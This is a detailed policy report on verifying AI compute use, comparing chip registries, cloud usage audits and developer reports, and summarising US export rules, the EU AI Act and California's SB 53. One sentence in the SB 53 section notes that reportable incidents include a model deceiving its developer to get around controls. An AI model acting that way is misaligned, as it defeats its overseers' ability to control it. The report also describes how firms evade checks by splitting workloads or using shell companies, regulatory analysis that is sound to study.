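Reason traces the holes to two sources. Active failures are mistakes and rule violations by people who work directly with the system, such as the operators at Chernobyl who switched off successive safety systems. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers and managers introduced earlier, sometimes by years, such as understaffing, unworkable procedures and alarms that nobody trusts. Managers can find and fix latent conditions before an accident, but the exact form of the next mistake is hard to predict.

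An overworked regulator would be a hidden weakness shared by every reporting layer, because the same few people would read all three reports. If they fail to follow up 10% of flagged cases, the overall miss rate rises from 0.8% to about 11%, and improving the checks will hardly change it. Staff also have reason to stop taking flags seriously when a rule flags 28 honest firms for each violator.

Downer describes the same difficulty in engineering. A system with backups needs something to decide when one part has failed, and engineers can't keep adding backups for that decision-maker, since each would need its own supervisor. A second office could reread a sample of the files, but somebody still has to make the final decision.

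### Sagan's warning and the replies

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding safeguards, including these guards, could make a site less safe.

An extra safeguard can add a new way for all the safeguards to fail together. An extra aircraft engine may keep the plane flying when the others fail, but it may also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan's example assumes that 40% of engine failures do this, and he reports that a similar analysis led Boeing to give the 777 two engines. Adding guards raises the chance that one of them is working for the attackers. More reports on AI computing would give more people access to sensitive data, and one corrupt official could warn a violator about an inspection.

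Sagan also expects people to take less care when they think somebody else will catch their mistakes, which he calls social shirking. A cloud provider might skip a difficult ownership check because it assumes the chip seller has already done one.

His third concern is overconfidence. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his account of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the seals in a booster rocket. Four managers at the company that made the booster had wanted to postpone the launch, but they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that there was a backup seal, which the cold had stiffened too. A government could make a similar mistake by approving riskier chip exports because it expects cloud reports to reveal any misuse.

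Bunn accepts that guards affect each other's work but objects that there is no public data on how strongly. In Sagan's shirking example, each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so guards who start at 75% become useless once there are six of them. If each extra guard instead removes 15% of the remaining effectiveness, it never reaches zero.

The choice between subtracting percentage points and reducing by a percentage also matters for three reporting layers. Suppose each check catches 80% of violations on its own. If every added check lowers each check's catch rate by 15 percentage points, three checks together miss 12.5% of violations, slightly more than the 12.3% that two miss. If every added check instead lowers each catch rate by 15% of its current value, three miss 7.5% and two miss 10.2%. With a 5% reduction of this kind, three miss only 2.1%. Whether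 a third layer helps therefore depends on how much each added check lowers the catch rates, which nobody knows.

Larger guard forces also have advantages that Sagan's examples leave out. Bunn notes that with more guards, any critical task can require two people, so a single traitor can't cause a disaster. Separate agencies for chip sales and cloud reports would give some of the same protection, because a corrupt official in one could not clear a firm in the other.

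Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of Sagan's argument. Security first improved as managers hired guards, then declined because the capacity to supervise them stayed fixed and infiltrators got in more easily. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse, but overconfidence alone did not cause a decline. The simulation uses no data from real facilities, so it shows that the mechanism is consistent but not how often it occurs. Still, it suggests that a government should expand the staff who check reports before it adds more reports.

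Bunn would settle such questions with exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a facility. A regulator could similarly send testers with false papers to buy chips and rent computing power. The results would show, for the first time with real data, how often each check misses a false buyer. If testers used the same false identity with both the chip seller and the cloud provider, the results would also show how often the two checks fail together.

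### When the disagreement is the alarm

Ghaffarzadegan also notes that George Apostolakis doubts extra guards count as redundancy, since a single guard can't necessarily do the whole job. This objection applies even more strongly to AI reporting. A chip seller can screen a buyer but cannot see a training run, and a cloud provider's log of lawful computing hours contains nothing suspicious by itself.

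*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes safeguards that come closer to true redundancy. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, each of which could verify compliance alone if implemented in full: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. These approaches still share some weaknesses, since a small and loyal team, for example, could defeat both the whistleblower program and the interviews.

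Reconciliation, as in the balances of chips and computing time, works differently because it detects problems when records disagree. A run that the developer omits escapes notice only if the provider's log is also false in a way that matches. The miss rate is therefore the chance that both records are false in matching ways, not the product of the two reports' separate miss rates.

Honest errors also have different effects when records are compared. If each of two records is wrong for 5% of honest firms, nearly 10% of those firms will show a mismatch. Waiting for a second mismatch doesn't help the way waiting for a second flag does. When three records describe the same quantity, a single clerical error in the provider's log produces two mismatches, one with the seller's record and one with the developer's.

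A third record can still help locate the error, because when two records agree, the error is probably in the other one. Downer traces this idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who proposed in 1956 to feed the same data to several identical machines and accept the majority's answer. Majority voting is dangerous when records come from the same source. A developer that owns its data center can supply two false records that agree, and they would outvote an accurate one from the chip seller.

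It therefore matters who wrote the records being compared. In the cloud audits that Avellar and Grunewald describe, the provider adds up each customer's jobs and checks the total against the hours it billed. This can catch mistakes, but a dishonest provider could alter both figures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have national authorities compare the clusters that owners declare with chip distribution records from other companies. According to the draft, even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point, so hiding it would also require changing a supplier's books.

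## Proposals to combine the layers, and the case for a single checkpoint

Researchers have designed several systems that would give a regulator records from more than one layer. The designs differ mainly in who reports, who receives the reports and what happens when the records disagree.

### The first designs

In Shavit's 2023 design, an international group of governments would keep the directory of chip owners. The first entries would come from the factories, since fewer than two dozen in the world could make suitable chips at the time. Owners would update the directory when they resold or lost chips. A company training a model would send the regulator hashes of its training records, which are short codes calculated from the files that commit the company to them without revealing their contents. Inspectors would check a sample of chips for signs of tampering and compare each chip's log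 with the company's hashes. If a company refused, the regulator would treat that as a sign of guilt.

Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching a training run of roughly 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate assumes that the world has 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and that each inspector carries out 1,000 inspections a year. The number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the number of chips, so 20 million chips would take about 460 inspectors.

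A year later, Sastry and colleagues described reports from all three layers. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer in a ledger, which auditors could use to find diverted chips and decide who was liable. Cloud providers and developers would report large amounts of computing to a regulator. Sastry and colleagues think these reports could give real assurance only if they were accurate and secure and outside auditors also checked them. They worry less about factories leaving chips off the ledger, because instruments on the production equipment could reveal the extra output.

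Heim and colleagues would have the cloud provider do much of the checking. If a customer's usage didn't match its declared work, the provider would ask for an explanation, much as a bank asks about a suspicious payment. If the provider still had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, it would tell the government. It could also refuse to supply chips for a very large run until the developer proved it had notified the government.

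A provider with this much responsibility also needs supervision. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, a chip registry to confirm that providers have declared all their clusters, and perhaps licenses. When the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners, Heim and colleagues expect the two to have unusually strong incentives to agree on a false report, and would add whistleblower programs or direct government inspections.

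All these systems need a reporting threshold, and a customer can try to stay under it by splitting a large workload into smaller parts, which is called compute structuring. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to BIS, recommended two ways to watch for this. First, US cloud companies would report every six months how much computing they had sold to each region of the world. A sharp rise in small purchases from China, for example, could mean that developers there were splitting up large runs, or sending minor jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. Second, cloud companies would share information about customers approaching the threshold.

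The regional totals would be easy to collect, because providers probably track them already. But they can't identify a customer, so providers sharing information with each other matters more for finding a particular hidden run.

### Ten ways to check exported chips

In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald published the most practical of these proposals. They focused on US export controls and chose ten methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could start using within about a year.

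| Method | What it checks | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Export document tracing | The papers for a random sample of chips, from the maker to the final facility | Low |
| On-site inspection | Serial numbers of chips in the data center | High |
| Remote video inspection | The same chips, through fixed cameras | Medium |
| Video walkthrough | The same chips, filmed by staff who follow an auditor's instructions | Medium |
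| Random return request | Whether the owner can send back a chosen chip at short notice | High |
| Delay-based location check | How quickly a chip answers a server in a known place | High |
| Enhanced KYC check | The buyer's owners, managers and intended use | Medium |
| KYC compliance audit | Whether the exporter carried out its KYC checks properly | Medium |
| Line-of-business check | Whether the declared use fits the customer's business | Low |
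| Compute provisioning audit | How much computing a cloud provider supplied to each customer | Medium |

A high rating means that state-backed buyers, companies using shell firms and smuggling brokers would all find the method hard to evade. A medium-rated method has gaps that a sophisticated buyer could use, and a moderately funded buyer acting alone could defeat a low-rated one. Avellar and Grunewald assigned these ratings by their own judgment, without trials. The other systems described here also exist only as designs, so nobody knows how many violations any of them would catch.

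The three methods with a high rating all test the chip itself, while the two with a low rating compare documents. If the ratings are right, matching different companies' documents will achieve little unless somebody can trace a serial number to a working machine. Neither of the two methods for checking what customers do with chips rates above medium.

Besides the risk of forgery, document tracing is limited because sellers have little liability for what happens after a resale. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use it mainly to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries don't sell directly to prohibited customers. It wouldn't cover indirect sales, where chips most easily disappear.

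During on-site inspections, inspectors compare the serial numbers in a data center with those that BIS has on file. BIS's records of license applications and export filings show everything ever shipped to a customer, not what should be in the building today. Only data centers in a special export program must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that duty to other data centers, which would give inspectors a current list to compare with the machines. Inspectors would also have to check that the machines work, since prosecutors allege that smugglers linked to the server builder Super Micro set up dummy servers with copied labels.

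In a random return request, BIS would pick a serial number from a central registry and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The short deadline makes it hard to retrieve a chip from another country. The method works best against large-scale resale. If a buyer had secretly resold 200 of its 10,000 chips, about 114 requests would give BIS a 90% chance of asking for at least one of them. If the buyer had resold only 20, BIS would need nearly 1,100 requests, which would annoy an honest owner.

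The location check costs much less per chip. A chip would answer messages from servers at known places, and because signals take time to travel, a fast answer shows that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. Engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and NVIDIA is developing its own. The check can't locate a chip in a warehouse, though, and an owner might mislead it by rerouting traffic.

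The KYC compliance audit comes closest to reconciliation. Exporters would upload their customer checks to a BIS platform, and software would compare them with export licenses and shipment records. It would flag duplicate reports, reports for the wrong facility, and any customer whose purchases passed a set level without a KYC report. Without the comparison to its own shipment records, an exporter could avoid scrutiny by not filing.

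The compute provisioning audit of cloud companies would produce a report twice a year on the total FLOP supplied to each large customer. It is the only one of the ten methods that measures computing. BIS did not directly regulate cloud access as of July 2026, so it would have to require the audits as a condition of a chip license or obtain clearer powers.

### International versions

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would have chip makers report production and sales to an international body. Inspectors would compare these reports with factory output logs, customs papers, and purchase and usage data from large cloud users. Certified outside auditors would visit the data centers. Software would look for anomalies, such as a chip registered to one laboratory that starts reporting from another region, or a site whose computing hours exceed its declared projects. The international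 body might have no power to punish, so national governments would fine companies, refuse export licenses or cut off firmware updates.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a stricter system. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would find existing chips by combining mandatory reports and supply-chain records with intelligence, power data and inspections of suspicious sites. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the governing council. Penalties would start with sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort members would act to disrupt a forbidden project.

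The limit of 16 chips, a rule about location, would do much to enforce the ban even without any reports on use. At 40% utilization, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so one such group would need about five years to reach the banned level. But it would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, so owners could carry out many of the runs that need approval without anyone noticing.

### What a combined system needs

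Matching records requires shared identifiers. For chips, this could be the serial number or a cryptographic code built into the hardware. Companies are harder to match, because the chip seller may record a reseller, the data center a parent company, and the regulator the subsidiary that develops the model. Avellar and Grunewald would attach a customer number, facility addresses and license numbers to each KYC report, and would collect the company's registration number and ultimate owners. Records in all three layers would need the same customer number, as well as dates so that chips in transit aren't mistaken for missing ones.

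A single body must also have the legal right to see all the records. If a chip agency and a cloud agency cannot exchange data, each may find its own files consistent and miss discrepancies between the two sets. Heim and colleagues suggest a central authority in the US Commerce Department that would deal with both cloud providers and developers and work closely with BIS. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives the task to an international body, which would be better at handling chips that cross borders but would need the consent of many governments.

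The regulator can check only a sample of the chips. If it samples from the owner's inventory, it may miss chips the owner has secretly sold, but those chips are still on the original seller's list. A simple way to combine the two layers is to draw serial numbers from the seller's list and ask the owner to produce those chips. This doesn't require a complete account of either layer.

When a chip is missing or a total doesn't match, an inspection should follow. Avellar and Grunewald propose location checks as a continuous first test, with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. They also stress that detecting a violation doesn't punish anyone, so investigators and prosecutors must take over once it is confirmed.

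BIS has too few staff to do all this, so Avellar and Grunewald rely heavily on accredited auditors. BIS would keep a list of approved firms, which would file their findings in a standard format so that computers can compare them. No such accreditation system exists yet. An auditor whom the exporter chooses and pays has a reason to overlook problems, but BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and repeating some of their inspections. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods depend to some degree on documents from the exporter or owner, who might falsify them.

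### Keeping the records confidential

A file that links chips to their owners, and owners to their training runs, would reveal which company is preparing a large model and roughly when. This creates a risk of espionage. Sastry and colleagues also point out that an official who leaves the regulator for a competing company could take valuable knowledge along.

Cloud and software companies have raised similar objections. When the Commerce Department proposed customer checks for foreign cloud users in 2024, i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, warned that the checks could harm users who value the security of personal and commercial information. BSA, a software industry group, asked the department to limit the AI reports to foreign customers with access to a specified, very large amount of computing, such as 10^26 FLOP.

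A high threshold would keep most customers out of the database. Heim and colleagues add that the few who remain are nearly all corporations, which privacy laws generally protect less than individuals. Their trade secrets remain a concern. A high threshold also makes structuring (splitting purchases to stay below the threshold) easier. Heim and Egan's regional totals would partly compensate for that by covering smaller customers without naming them.

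Another answer is to leave detailed records with the companies. A cloud provider would keep its usage logs and disclose them only when it suspected a violation or received a lawful request. This would greatly reduce what a spy could steal from the regulator. But the regulator can't find a mismatch in records it doesn't have, so the provider would have to make the comparison. That is acceptable if the provider is independent, but much less so if it owns the developer.

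Heim and Egan suggest that providers look for shared customers using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common while keeping the others secret. Each provider would learn only that a customer close to the threshold was also using a lot of computing elsewhere. The method finds only exact matches, so it would miss a customer that used a different shell company at each provider, unless both providers had recorded the same ultimate owner.

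To protect the model itself, Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a group of chips that has no outside connection and that both the company and the inspectors trust. The company would load its training records there, and software would check that they match the hashes the company sent earlier. The cluster would then repeat short parts of the training and release only the result of the check. Shavit expects such clusters to be difficult to maintain, because they must be able to reproduce each company's training.

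Many newer chips, including the H100, also have a secure area that can prove a fact about a computation without revealing the code or data. Customers might use it, for example, to prove they had run a safety test. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

These techniques protect code and data better than they protect the size and timing of a run. A regulator needs to know both size and timing to reconcile totals of computing time, and a competitor might pay a lot for either. Any system that reconciles these totals would therefore have to give the regulator some confidential information.

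### The case for one checkpoint

A government could avoid many of these difficulties by choosing a single layer and enforcing its rules properly. One agency would collect one set of records under one definition, and companies would know who was responsible for an error. Nobody would spend months explaining mismatches caused by delivery delays, and no office would hold a combined file that spies could steal. The money saved on second and third reports could pay for inspections, which Avellar and Grunewald rate above document checks.

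Chips are a natural place for such a checkpoint because they are physical objects made in a handful of factories. Sastry and colleagues think it would be very difficult to build a secret factory for chips anywhere near the most advanced. The location servers would cost at most $12.5 million a year. If the law restricts only who may have chips or where they may be, the regulator doesn't need to know what the chips are computing.

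Heim and Egan make the best argument for the cloud. Once an exporter has sold a chip, the government has no direct control over its resale or use, but a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time. Providers also measure usage for billing, so requiring them to track the total would add little work. Heim and Egan suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold.

They also think a very large customer would be hard for a cloud provider to overlook. At the end of 2023, anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, and a run of 10^26 FLOP on rented chips would have cost at least $350 million. On this view, providers know the few companies capable of such a run well, and a separate check by the chip seller would mostly repeat the provider's work.

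### What a single checkpoint would miss

The argument is strong on cost and clarity. Its weakness is that each layer lacks information that the others have.

| Event | Chip checkpoint only | Cloud checkpoint only | Developer checkpoint only |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner secretly resells chips | Inspections can find it | Misses it | Misses it |
| A customer trains an unreported model on rented chips | Misses it | Can notice the heavy use | Misses it |
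| A developer trains an unreported model in its own data center | Misses it | Depends on the developer's own report | Misses it |
| A customer trains several small models on a large cluster | Can't tell it from one large run | May mistake it for one large run | Can explain it |

A company with 100,000 H100s in an approved data center could complete three training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. Even a perfect registry would show nothing unusual, because every chip would still be in the right place with the right owner. Shavit's logging chips could reveal the runs, but inspectors need the developer's training records to interpret the logs, so the regulator would again be using two layers.

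A cloud checkpoint, by contrast, can measure computing on the machines that providers declare, but it provides no information about chips in an undeclared facility. This is partly why Heim and colleagues, who favor a large role for cloud providers, also want a chip registry.

Customers can also turn to providers in other countries. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET (2024), urged BIS to agree with US allies on common customer checks and AI reporting rules. Borders also weaken a national chip checkpoint, but chips have to cross them physically, while a customer can rent chips in another country without leaving home.

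Structuring is the hardest case to judge. Heim and colleagues argue that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would have to split the next one among more than ten providers to keep every part below it. Few providers have enough chips, so this would be hard to do in secret. But a developer willing to settle for a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could divide it between two providers, and each would see only 6 × 10^25. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that providers record the speed of the rented cluster as well as the total computing used, since a cluster fast enough for a reportable run deserves attention even if the customer leaves early.

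A developer checkpoint would be the cheapest and would produce the most detailed reports on the model, but it would not work at all against a company that doesn't file them.

The case for a single checkpoint is therefore strongest for a rule about possession, such as an export ban or a limit on how many chips a company may own. To enforce a duty to report large training runs, a regulator needs at least a list of chips to know which data centers should be reporting, and usage records to know how much computing those centers did. The developer then reports what the computing was for.

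Cross-checking can work without three full reports. Cloud providers could file usage totals for their largest customers and developers could report their runs, while chip sellers kept serial numbers and delivery records for auditors to sample. Sellers would have no regular report to write, and the regulator would hold less confidential data. The main drawback would be slower detection, because a missing chip might go unnoticed until an auditor happened to ask for it.

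## What chip sellers, data centers and developers must report now

As of December 2026, no government receives regular reports from chip sellers, data centers and developers alike. Most reporting requirements for chip sellers and foreign data centers come from US export controls, while those for developers come from the European Union and individual US states. Data centers inside the United States appear to have no general requirement to report their chips or customers.

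The newest US rules use "super intelligence" or "SI" where earlier ones used "artificial intelligence" or "AI". A footnote in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, traces the wording to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. Only the name has changed, so the rule's "advanced SI semiconductors" are the same kind of product that BIS called "AI commodities" in January.

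### Exports from the United States

A company that ships AI chips abroad files a declaration in the government's Automated Export System before the chips leave. For air freight, the deadline is two hours before takeoff. The declaration identifies the exporter and the recipient and gives the type, quantity and value of the goods. The Census Bureau and the customs service run the system, and BIS uses the filings to enforce export controls.

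If the shipment needs a license, the exporter applies to BIS before shipping it. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review applications.

BIS asks for much more when the chips are going to China. It used to presume it would refuse license applications for these exports. Since January 15, 2026, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it has reviewed them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X and NVIDIA's H200, which has about the same TPP as the H100, fall below both limits.

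To qualify, the applicant must give BIS the chip's technical specifications and the number of units it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. Exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of the computing power that US customers have received in the same product, so a seller that had delivered a million H200s in the United States could export up to 500,000. An independent US laboratory must test a sample before each shipment to confirm the specifications, though the test cannot establish who will use the chips. The laboratory may have no financial interest in the deal beyond its fee.

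BIS relies on the buyer for that. The exporter passes on the buyer's description of how it checks its customers, and a list of any remote users in China, Russia, Iran or five other listed places. The list also covers users elsewhere with a headquarters or parent company in one of those places. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer won't transfer models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license without BIS's agreement.

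One application therefore contains information about the seller, the data center and the people training models. But most of what BIS learns about the last two comes from the buyer through the seller, and BIS has no second record to compare it with. BIS does plan to check the certifications routinely.

### The November 2026 rule and five more countries

The November rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, on November 19, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and may revise it. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although BIS will have to process the licenses and reports.

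The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States need no license as long as they are reported.

Accounts differ on who has to report. According to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the exempt US companies file every month. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) assigns the duty to whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. The law firm's account is probably safer on this point because it follows the regulation section by section, but only Stan gives the monthly schedule.

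Who files these reports affects what BIS can check. If the exporter files, BIS gets another record from the seller. It could compare that record with the export declaration, but both might come from the same invoices. A recipient's report would instead come from the company that holds the chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have US headquarters, so these reports may cover a large share of the chips that go to the five countries.

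BIS also receives reports from further up the supply chain. Its January 2025 rule for chip factories and packaging companies, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025), is partly meant to improve their reports on newer customers, because a prohibited company could hide behind an unfamiliar chip designer and have a foreign factory make its chips.

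Established designers such as NVIDIA are on an approved list. Newer ones can have a provisional "authorized" status, which requires quarterly reports, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*. Since April 13, 2026, a designer keeps this status for only 180 days after applying for full approval. The November rule gives some unapproved designers fewer ways to show that their chips don't need a license, depending on where the designer or its parent is based. The quarterly reports therefore cover a small and changing group of designers, not the companies that sell most AI chips.

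Other governments have begun to collect records of the same shipments. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required permits for high-performance US AI chips that leave or pass through the country, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). A chip that goes from California to Malaysia and on to a third country should appear in both a US export declaration and a Malaysian permit. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix had left the country lawfully.

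### Sales inside the United States

Chip sellers in the United States do not appear to have any general duty to report sales to other companies in the country. Export controls apply when goods leave the country, move from one foreign country to another, or change hands or use within a foreign country. They do not cover a sale from NVIDIA to a data center in Texas unless NVIDIA knows that the buyer intends to export the chips.

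The closest thing to a report on domestic sales is the US shipment total in an H200-class license application. It is a single number for each product and doesn't include customers' names or locations. NVIDIA can only estimate where some of its indirect customers use their chips, so the total for use in the United States may depend on estimates.

The total also leaves out the chips that matter most for the largest training runs. Exporters report it only for products they want to sell to China under the January rule, and chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more don't qualify. BIS can therefore learn from these applications how many H200s American customers have received, but not how many faster chips.

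### Data centers outside the United States

For years, export controls covered the sale of a chip but not its rental. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS said in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export rules. BIS repeated this position in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

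The other main part of the November rule narrows this freedom. A company now needs a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if it knows the data center will provide a significant amount of computing to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5, the group of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The rule applies if either the customer's own headquarters or its ultimate parent's is in one of these places, so it covers customers such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company.

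A significant amount means more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s. At 40% utilization, they would perform roughly 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, just short of 10^25. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover most renters who could train a model with that much compute.

Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data center or to several linked ones, meaning sites that share resources and balance workloads as one system. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, the total is about 12.7 million TPP and the suppliers need a license. If the sites are not linked, each provides only 6.3 million TPP.

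If a data center starts serving such customers above the threshold after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator, or another party making the transfer, must apply for a license, even if that party had no part in the original export. Data centers that were already doing so when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

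Under US export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including the customers' direct and indirect owners. A seller and a data center may therefore both have to run a know-your-customer check on the same renter. Neither has to send BIS the result if it concludes that no license is necessary.

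Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop, needs no license. According to EconoTimes, this exemption also depends on reports.

The rule covers only some training runs in foreign data centers, because it applies based on where the customer is headquartered. An American or French developer could train a model with 10^26 FLOP in Malaysia without anyone reporting the run under this provision. The rule also appears to leave out data centers in the US, because buying chips there involves no export.

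### The twice-yearly chip count

The validated end user (VEU) program imposes the most detailed duty on data centers. A validated end user is a company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has vetted in advance so that it can receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. The bureau's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, as they stood in August 2026, require such a company to send a chip count to BIS and other agencies every February 1 and August 1.

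The count also covers the company's parents and subsidiaries. For each facility, it gives the number and types of chips bought, approved for export, transferred and installed. It includes chips that have been lost, damaged, relocated or resold, and chips that have arrived but are not yet running. These are almost exactly the figures a regulator needs to reconcile chips sold with chips installed. The company must keep its records for five years and show them to BIS on request, and it must report thefts, losses and tampering in transit within 30 days.

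The guidelines could even provide some information about chips in the United States. An American company with worldwide approval may not place more than half of its AI computing power abroad, and checking that limit on the reporting dates requires a total for its domestic chips. The total would count chips held, and would be available only for companies that had chosen to join.

It is unclear whether the next report, in February 2027, is still due. The guidelines entered the regulations with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created a worldwide licensing system. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the legal category for advanced AI model weights. The guidelines use that category to restrict training abroad, so at least those restrictions can no longer work as written. BIS created the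 data center program earlier, in an October 2024 rule, and companies may still have to report under that rule or under the terms of their own authorizations.

### The lapsed proposals for US cloud companies

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of all their foreign customers. The companies would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer's order could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity.

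In September 2024, BIS proposed quarterly reports from US companies that planned training runs of more than 10^26 operations or owned very large computing clusters. A cluster qualified if its chips could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second and its network carried more than 300 gigabits per second. Reaching that computing speed takes about 101,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days at 40% utilization.

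These thresholds would have left out nearly everyone, but the agency that already had the export files would also have received reports on both the largest clusters and the largest training runs. No US rule now brings all these records together in one agency. The agency could have asked why a cluster of 100,000 chips had no declared training run, or where a declared run had taken place.

Both proposals drew on Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. Neither became a final rule. The customer checks also rested on a January 2021 executive order, and the quarterly reports on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government require information from industry. The revocation left those two authorities in place, so a later administration could try again without waiting for Congress.

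In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and the law California adopted a year later has no such requirement.

In the European Union, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report their energy performance each year to a European database. The filings include electricity use and the equipment's rated power, which might help an investigator notice a large facility. They don't list AI chips or customers, so the investigator could not use them to connect the facility to a training run.

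### What developers owe the European Union

Of the laws on developers considered here, only the EU AI Act requires a company to notify a regulator because a model has passed a compute threshold. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets that condition or the company learns that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers can know this before training ends because they reserve computing power well in advance.

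The notification must show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means giving an estimate of the computation. The developer also keeps technical documents that cover the computation used, the training time and the energy consumed, and the Commission's AI Office can ask for them. The office could use the computation and training time to estimate how many chips a run needed, but it has no list of chips to check that estimate against.

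The duty has applied since August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duty began. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. Its delays mainly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and it leaves the notification requirement at 10^25 FLOP in place.

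The Act covers companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, so a developer that kept a model only for its own research outside Europe might never have to notify anyone.

Developers of models above the threshold must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other kinds of harm.

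### California, New York and the federal government

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. The strictest requirements apply to developers whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model by the time they release it.

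Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. Critical safety incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

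SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the state the size of a training run, the number of chips it used or the name of its cloud provider. Whether a developer must report depends on a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the developer itself judges whether it has crossed it. A company that wrongly concluded it had stayed below the threshold would have no reason under the law to send anything that could reveal the mistake.

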